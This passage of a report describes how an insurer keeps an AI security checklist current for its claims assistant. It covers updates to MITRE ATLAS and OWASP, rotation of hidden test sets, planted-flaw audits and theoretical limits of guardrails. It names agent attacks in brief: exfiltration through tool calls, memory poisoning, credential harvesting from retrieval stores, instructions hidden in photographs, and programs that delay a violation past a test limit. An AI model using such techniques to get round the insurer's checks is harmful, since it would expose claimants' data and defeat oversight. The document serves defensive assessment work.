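| MITRE ATLAS | Five dated updates by October 2025, then v5.1.0 in November and v5.4.0 in February 2026 | Monthly, as announced in May 2026 |
| MITRE ATT&CK | v19 in April 2026 and v20 in October 2026, among others | None given here |
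| OWASP Top 10 for language models | New edition in September 2026 | None given here |
| OWASP AISVS | v1.0 by July 2026 | No fixed calendar |
| OWASP ASVS | v5.0.0 in May 2025 | None given here |
| NIST attack taxonomy | New edition in March 2025, draft of the next in November 2026 | None given here |
| CSA AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.1 guidelines in June 2026 | None given here |
| AIUC-1 | An update in early 2026 and a release on 15 July 2026, among others | Quarterly |

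Of the checklist's sources, ATLAS changes the fastest. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists three updates in 2024 and five in the first ten months of 2025. The September 2025 data had 66 techniques, and by November there were 84, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases. By contrast, arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* dates version 4.0.3 of OWASP's web standard to 2021 and version 5.0.0 to May 2025. An annual review would suit the web standard but would leave the insurer up to a dozen ATLAS releases behind.

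AISVS falls somewhere between them. OWASP adds an attack or defence once it is established enough to specify and test. This keeps speculative items out, but the standard will lag behind the threat lists, so the insurer will sometimes have to write its own item first.

Other schemes include a schedule in their rules. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says AIUC updates the standard quarterly. AIUC-1 also requires outside experts to repeat several kinds of test at least every three months. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for independent assessments at least once a year and after events such as a new model, a new regulation or a security incident.

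A quarterly schedule doesn't keep every detail current. AIUC-1's July 2026 release still lists NIST's 2023 attack taxonomy as a suggested starting point for testers, although AIUC's own submission cites the 2025 edition. The taxonomy is only an example within the standard, but checklist owners easily overlook such references.

### Comparing a new release with the checklist

The comparison begins with the publisher's change log. MITRE publishes a machine-readable one for ATT&CK and distributes ATLAS as a data file, so a short program can list the differences between two releases. Comparing totals isn't enough. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April gives 222 techniques for the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks, and its *Updates* (2026) for October gives 227, but the difference of five doesn't show how many existing entries MITRE rewrote.

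The checklist owner then separates real changes from changes of name or structure. In September 2025, MITRE renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". A program that matches entries by name would report one threat removed and one added. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic Defense Evasion in two and published guidance for the transition. Such a split can break every local link to the old heading, even if the attacks are the same.

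For each real change, the owner looks for a checklist item that already covers it and records one of four results: covered, item needs editing, new item needed, or not applicable. The table shows the results for four techniques that MITRE added in September 2025.

| New ATLAS technique | Claims assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | A tool call could carry claim data out | Covered by AST-01 |
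| Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions | An attacker could ask the model to list its tools | Edit the attack test for standing instructions to include tools |
| RAG Credential Harvesting | Staff may have left passwords in documents in the retrieval store | New item: a scan of the store finds no passwords or keys |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | The assistant keeps no memory between claims | Not applicable, unless the team adds memory |

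When the insurer marks a threat "not applicable", it should record the reason, because that reason can stop being true. If the claims IT team later gives the assistant a memory, the owner can find every threat the insurer dismissed because the assistant had no memory.

ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. The grades help the insurer prioritize its work, but it shouldn't wait for a real incident before adding an item, because fraudsters can very quickly adopt a published attack that needs only a doctored invoice.

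### Which approved components must meet a new item

A new component must meet the latest version of the checklist as soon as that version is released. For components already in use, the insurer sets deadlines, and it uses the inventory to find the ones a new checklist item affects. Requiring them all to comply immediately would put dozens on hold, while exempting them all would leave the oldest components with the weakest checks.

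| Situation | Deadline for an approved component |
|---|---|
| Attackers are using the attack and can reach the component | Five working days |
| New mandatory item, Tier 3 | 30 days |
| Other new item, Tier 3 | 60 days |
| New item, Tier 2 | 90 days |
| New item, Tier 1 | The next re-assessment, within a year |
| New legal duty | The date in the law |

Until the deadline, the form for a live component may show "not checked" against the new item. After that, the usual decision rules apply, and a live component that fails a mandatory item is taken out of use. Short deadlines also remove most of the benefit of rushing a component through assessment just before a stricter checklist appears.

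In the five-day case, the team can restrict the component while the assessor works. For example, if fraudsters started hiding instructions in photographs, the insurer could stop giving handlers summaries of claims with photographs until the tests were complete.

Suppose the password scan becomes a non-mandatory item in February 2027. The owner searches the inventory for components with a retrieval store and finds six. The scan is due within 60 days for the claims assistant and within 90 days for a Tier 2 tool that searches staff handbooks. The insurer doesn't have to fully reopen either approval, because the new item doesn't cast doubt on the old results.

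### Other reasons to change the checklist

Threat lists collect what has happened across many organisations. Vulnerability notices are more specific and usually name a product and the affected versions, so the platform team can search the inventory and the AI bill of materials for a match the same day. Most notices lead to a software update, which then requires a partial re-assessment of one component. A new checklist item is needed only if the existing items would have missed the same kind of flaw.

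Incidents at other organisations can give early warning. Cunningham and Dotter describe the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, which MITRE produced to analyse new incidents faster. The insurer's own near misses are at least as useful. AIUC defines a near miss as an event that could have become an incident but was prevented by timely detection, a working control or other circumstances, and suggests recording which control limited the loss. A refused request to see somebody else's claim is one example, and the attack behind it belongs in the test set.

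Failed tests and repeated exceptions show where the checklist may be at fault. If eight of ten components fail an item, the platform may lack a control they all need, or the requirement may be unreasonable. The checklist's owner should find out which before changing the wording, because relaxing the item would reduce the number of failures in either case and could hide a missing control.

### How test sets wear out

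A fixed set of attacks loses value through leakage and saturation. Leakage occurs when the cases reach the people or models being tested. The claims IT team may see the failed cases and adjust the prompt until they pass, or a public test set may end up in a model's training data. The hosted provider also receives every case that the insurer sends to the fallback. Saturation occurs when nearly every version passes, so the results no longer show which version is better. If two versions both resist all 598 false-note attacks, the true attack success rate for each could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.5%.

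New cases help distinguish leakage from saturation. If the assistant resists the old cases but often fails on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked. If it resists both sets but the adaptive testers still break in, the cases are too easy. If the testers also fail, the assistant may simply be resistant to attack, and harder cases are worth writing only if the insurer needs to compare versions.

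The insurer keeps its test cases hidden from the claims IT team and replaces a quarter of them every three months. It never sends some of the cases to the hosted provider. To keep results comparable, the assessor runs the new cases on the current release as well as its proposed replacement, with the same grader and number of attempts. Suppose the insurer replaces 157 of its 628 payment cases and gets these results:

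| Release | Payments raised in 471 old cases | Payments raised in 157 new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, in use | 2 | 6 |
| 1.1, proposed | 0 | 6 |

The run on release 1.0 shows that the new cases are harder for both releases. Without it, release 1.1 would seem to have become worse, with six successful attacks instead of two. Both releases fail, because the limit is two successful attacks in 628. Release 1.0 is already live, so its failure is a reason for re-assessment, even though nobody has changed the software.

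If release 1.0 had failed on only one of the new cases, release 1.1 would be better on the old attacks but worse on the new ones. That would point to a different problem, possibly that the team had tuned release 1.1 to the attacks it already knew about.

For leaks, replacing a quarter of 2,995 cases would take about 750 new ones every three months. Many would be variations on the same idea, and someone who knows one variation can guess the others, so the testers should replace whole ideas. If the set contains 100 ideas, they could retire ten each quarter, along with all their variations. Retired cases go into an open set that the claims IT team can use to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. The monthly sample of doctored invoices for the fallback can also come from this set.

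### When to retire an item

OWASP allows a minor release to remove requirements that are obsolete, duplicated or superseded, and these are good reasons for the insurer to remove items too. A 100% pass rate is not a good reason, because the item may be why everyone passes. If contractors stopped sending pickle files after MOD-02 was introduced, they could start again once it was removed. It is better to automate such an item so that checking it takes no one's time.

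Before removing a superseded item, the owner checks that the replacement covers all of its pass conditions. The old number stays in the checklist with a note pointing to the new item, and no other item reuses it. AIUC did this when it merged E007, on documenting approvals of system changes, into E004. The old wording is also worth keeping because threats can return. In October 2026, MITRE restored a mobile attack technique that had last appeared in ATT&CK nine versions earlier.

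### The owner and the calendar

One named person has to own the checklist. It shouldn't be an assessor or someone who grants exceptions, because neither should be able to change the criteria. The insurer gives the job to a security standards manager in its compliance department. Assessors and component owners can propose changes, and the head of compliance approves each release.

| When | Work | Who does it |
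|---|---|---|
| Every working day | Match vulnerability notices with the inventory | Platform team |
| Every month | Compare the latest ATLAS release; review incidents and near misses | Checklist owner |
| 1 February, May, August and November | Release a new version; review failed tests, exceptions and other sources | Checklist owner |
| The same dates | Replace part of the hidden test set | Security testing team |
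| By 1 May each year | Review every item's wording, interval and source | Checklist owner and item owners |
| 1 June and 1 December | Complete the assistant's full assessment | Security testing team |

If nothing needs changing in a quarter, no new version is needed, but the owner still records the review. Urgent items don't wait for the next scheduled date. The May and November versions come out a month before the assistant's assessments are due, so the testers have time to use the new items and finish the ten-day adaptive test.

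## Measuring whether the assessment works

The insurer's gate would produce forms, decision records and change logs even if the assessors missed every serious flaw. To find out whether the gate reduces harm, the insurer has to measure the flaws that get past it and, ideally, compare its losses with those of similar companies that have no gate. It can measure missed flaws within a year, but no company can make the comparison alone.

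### Planting known flaws

The most direct test is to submit deliberately flawed components and count how many the assessors catch. The insurer's internal auditors prepare these components because they neither run the assessments nor own the checklist. They might prepare an adapter in pickle format whose hidden code only writes a harmless marker file, a connector with a live tool that is missing from the approved list, or an adapter trained to propose higher payments for an invented garage. A cooperating project team submits each component in the usual way. The deployment software has a list of the components' hashes, which the assessors can't see, and blocks the launch of any that pass the assessment.

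Suppose the assessors catch 17 of 20 planted flaws, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 62% to 97%, so the gate could be missing anywhere from 3% to 38% of flaws. Catching 85 of 100 would narrow the interval to between 76% and 91%, but planting 100 flaws would overwhelm a company with 40 approved components. Five per quarter is more realistic, and the insurer can pool several years' results if the gate hasn't changed much.

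The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws the assessors missed. If they found 34 real flaws in the same year, the components probably contained about 40 (34 / 0.85), so they missed about six. The ends of the interval give a range of one to 21 missed flaws.

This estimate assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Real flaws are probably harder to find, because auditors tend to plant flaws they have read about, and the checklist already covers many of those. The auditors should therefore plant a few flaws that match no checklist item. They should also submit some sound components, because a gate that held every component would catch all 20 flaws.

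### Measures from ordinary records

Four other measures need no planted components. Each can improve for a bad reason.

| Measure | How the insurer collects it | Bad reason for an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found after approval | Incident reports, later assessments and the adaptive tests | Nobody is looking |
| Share of approvals with an exception | Decision records | Assessors mark awkward items "not applicable" |
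| Time from submission to decision | Dates on the forms; the median and the slowest tenth | Assessors check less |
| Share of components that bypassed the gate | Comparison of the inventory with network traffic and payments to AI suppliers | Staff use private accounts that leave no trace |

For each flaw found after approval, the checklist owner records how it got through. If an item covered the flaw and the assessor marked it "met", the scoring guide or the assessor's work needs attention. If no item covered it, the checklist has a gap. If the flaw appeared after the assessment, a re-assessment trigger failed or was missing.

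Bypasses can matter more than missed flaws. Suppose the insurer uses payments and network traffic to identify 50 AI components, ten of which never went through the gate. If those ten average as many flaws as the rest, a gate that catches 85% of the flaws in the components it covers catches only 68% of the total (0.8 × 0.85). More thorough assessments could increase bypasses, because slower decisions give teams a reason to avoid the gate. The insurer should therefore look at decision times and bypasses together.

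### Why one company can't measure the effect on losses

Serious incidents are too rare for the insurer to learn much from its own losses. At the 0.1% limit for leaks and 200 attacks a year, it expects 0.2 successful attacks a year. Suppose the gate halved this to 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 + 0.1) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 235

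years of observation in each group. That could be 47 companies with a gate and 47 without, followed for five years. A cyber insurer with many clients could collect such data, but one company can't.

The evidence on AI frameworks falls far short of this. Huang and colleagues recalculated scores without attacking any system, and Blueinfy reported fewer redesigns but had no comparison group. Kim and colleagues went further and tried their assurance framework on two real systems, although neither trial focused on security. They interviewed four people for a tool that tagged business documents and seven for one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance.

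The interviews revealed that managers had pushed for the tagging tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that it was feasible, and that the team hadn't adequately consulted its intended users. But the company had already decommissioned the tool, so the assessment came too late to help. The researchers also used that case to design part of the framework, which makes the case a weak test of it. They examined neither system's data nor its measured performance, and the six outside experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation.

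Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a true test of effectiveness would require randomising organisations and following them over time. PwC, an accounting firm that could sell such assurance, helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues also cite a review by Kuehnert and colleagues, which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

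The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues say protocols and tools to "systematically audit and verify" AI security still need to be developed. RAND had independent reviewers check whether the authors' commercial interests had shaped the recommendations. Organisations adopting an AI security framework today should treat its effect on incidents as unproven.

### What surgical checklists achieved

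Surgery offers better data because complications are common and hospitals record them. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams confirmed the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) later studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had required them to publish how often they used a checklist.

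| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Before and after, no control group | Before and after, no control group |
| Size | 3,733 patients before, 3,955 after | 109,341 procedures before, 106,370 after |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Introduction of the checklist | A local leader, training and a full-time data collector at each site | No formal team training required |

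The fall in deaths in Ontario wasn't statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it rules out a reduction of nearly half, as in the first study, but not a modest benefit. The two studies also conflict less on deaths than their headline figures suggest, because the fall in the first study's four hospitals in high-income countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, wasn't significant either. Their conflicting results on complications are harder to explain, because complications in those four hospitals fell from 10.3% to 7.1%.

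One possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals filled in the checklist without really using it. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a complete checklist, but the researchers suspect that much of this difference came from which patients got one. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 used some educational programme or special intervention, which makes poor training a less convincing explanation.

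The first study may also have overstated the benefit. Staff often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching, and journals are more likely to publish successes. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In one of these, an American study, hospital staff received training and coaching along with the checklist. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths didn't change significantly.

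The share of completed forms is almost useless for judging whether an AI gate works. Haynes and colleagues also recorded whether staff carried out six specific safety measures, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. The insurer could likewise check, six months after launch, whether the database still rejects requests for other claims.

The comparison with surgical checklists is limited in two ways. Some AI controls could last better than surgical ones, because a database rule keeps working when staff are tired, while a spoken check depends on them every time. But fraudsters might study the AI checklist to find a way around it, a problem that doesn't arise with infections.

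### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government certificate for five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, defences against malware, and prompt security updates. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites data from 2022 in which certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, a minister put the figure at 92% and, according to the UK government's text, said that "we can now prove" the scheme works.

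The insurance data don't prove that, because companies choose whether to get certified and careful ones are more likely to do so. Suppose that the certificate has no effect, and that careful companies make a claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 5%. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of the others are, the claim rates are 1.4% and 4.2%, so certified companies make 67% fewer claims. This selection effect would have to be much stronger to explain a 92% gap, so the certificate may well account for some of it.

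Pye Tait Consulting acknowledges the problem, noting that certified organisations may be more inclined towards security. Those it surveyed thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. In the scheme's favour, the firm cites a 2015 study in which the five controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, which gives at least a plausible reason for fewer claims.

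The minister also said organisations have fewer supplier incidents when they require suppliers to hold the certificate. The evaluation published the same day provides little support for this claim. Among 315 respondents who used the scheme to manage their suppliers' security, 8% had noticed a reduction in incidents, 35% hadn't, and 57% were unsure or found it too difficult to say.

Take-up was also low. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate. It quoted a researcher at the think tank RUSI who said it was hard to know whether the scheme was value for money.

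The same selection problem will affect any claim that companies with an AI gate have fewer incidents. For a fairer comparison, researchers could offer free assessments to a randomly chosen half of the companies that apply, then compare incidents in that half, including at companies that decline the offer, with incidents in the other half. Incidents would still be rare, so the researchers could also have the same testers attack systems in both halves and compare how often they succeed.

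### Whether guardrails can ever stop every prompt

Even perfect data on losses wouldn't show that a system is safe from the next attack. Two theoretical papers argue that no fixed set of rules could guarantee that safety.

The first is by Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's attack taxonomy. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev assumes that everything an AI system does is computation, that a policy marks some prompts as unacceptable, and that a checker accepts a statement only with a proof it can verify. If prompts can be any length, infinitely many are unacceptable, because adding a harmless sentence to an unacceptable prompt makes another, longer one. The proof has five steps.

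1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. This is true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt.
3. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, the program outputs that prompt.
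4. This program contains the number n and a fixed amount of other code. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits (20 bits for a million), so for large n the program is far shorter than n bits.
5. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would output a prompt that no such program can output. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from these steps. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the programs that output a prompt, but a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing that length. A filter that rejected every prompt couldn't verify the statement either, yet no prompt would get past it. The search in the third step also assumes that a program can already identify the unacceptable prompts.

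Vassilev gives a second version for real models, whose prompts have a maximum length. This version has a similar gap, but Vassilev is right that, in practice, there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all.

The conclusion is still probably right for any assistant that has to read free text and remain useful. People in the Gray Swan competition hijacked agents built on all 13 models, and a language model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. In its June 2026 announcement of the proof, NIST reports Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

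### Whether a rulebook can clear every safe program

The second paper has a tighter proof but covers a narrower case. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers an AI agent that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The paper assumes that the programming language can express any computation and that programs can run for any length of time. The gatekeeper judges programs by their visible behaviour and must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

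Suppose the rule is "never open another customer's claim". An agent could write a program that first works on a puzzle and opens the claim only if it finds a solution. The program is safe exactly when the search never ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Watching the program can confirm a violation, but no rulebook can certify every safe program, because that would require identifying every endless search.

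Rules such as "the output never reveals a secret" and "every request eventually gets an answer" are even harder to check, because no rulebook can confirm every violation of them either.

A time limit makes the question answerable, but a checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them would. Pérez-Acle also proves that a gatekeeper can work from a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, as long as it may reject some safe programs. For example, an insurer could accept only scripts that add up invoice lines in a fixed format.

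Simulations suggest that the problem comes from hostile programs rather than ordinary ones. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% broke the safety rule. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the longest rule-breaking programs, but a 128-step test missed none of any length. An attacker who knows the test's limit can make a program wait until after the test ends to break the rule.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the claims assistant, which chooses among a few fixed tools and stops after 40 calls. It would apply if the insurer let the model write scripts of any kind and approved them by reading the code. Even then, the database could block a forbidden request when the script made it, so nobody would have to predict what the script would do.

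Pérez-Acle's advice on wording rules is useful for any checklist. Evidence can show whether a given payment met the requirement "the assistant records the handler's approval before it sends a payment", but no finite number of tests can prove that "the assistant never misuses a payment". If a requirement has to say "never", the insurer should use software to block the action.

Both papers are evidence against promises of complete security, but they don't show that an assessment is useless. If the insurer's components contain 40 flaws and the gate catches 34, the teams can fix those 34 before launch, even though no one can certify that only six remain.

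### The charge of box-ticking

Critics of checklists argue that organisations learn to produce the right documents and change little else. Kim and colleagues raise this concern about their own framework and suggest studying whether publishing assurance reports would make organisations more accountable. The table lists this criticism alongside the best responses to it, drawn from surgery and Cyber Essentials.

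| Charge | Reply |
|---|---|
| Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use of the checklist, and deaths didn't fall significantly. | Reported use may not be real use. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarises this response from Leape, a Harvard researcher. In the eight-hospital study, researchers measured what staff did, and it improved. |
| Organisations mostly get Cyber Essentials because customers or contracts require it. | They can still fix real faults. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer whose clients often require the certificate, found problems during an outside assessment that it could then correct. |
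| A certificate makes managers complacent. | Certified organisations rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those never certified. |

The replies also have weaknesses. People could use Leape's explanation to excuse any checklist that fails, unless someone separately measures actual use. Marl is only one company, and the report it appears in was commissioned by the scheme's owner. The certified organisations may have been more worried before they applied.

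The replies suggest a way for the insurer to test the critics' charge on its own gate. The auditors give half of the planted components perfect paperwork and a flaw that appears only in the running system. For example, a connector's documents might limit it to the open claim while its database account can read every claim. An assessor who relies on the documents will pass the connector, but sending the 20 test requests in CON-01 will reveal the flaw. If the assessors catch nine of the ten flaws that are visible in the documents but only two of the ten that appear only in the running system, the critics are right about this gate, and the insurer should replace document checks with tests on the running system.
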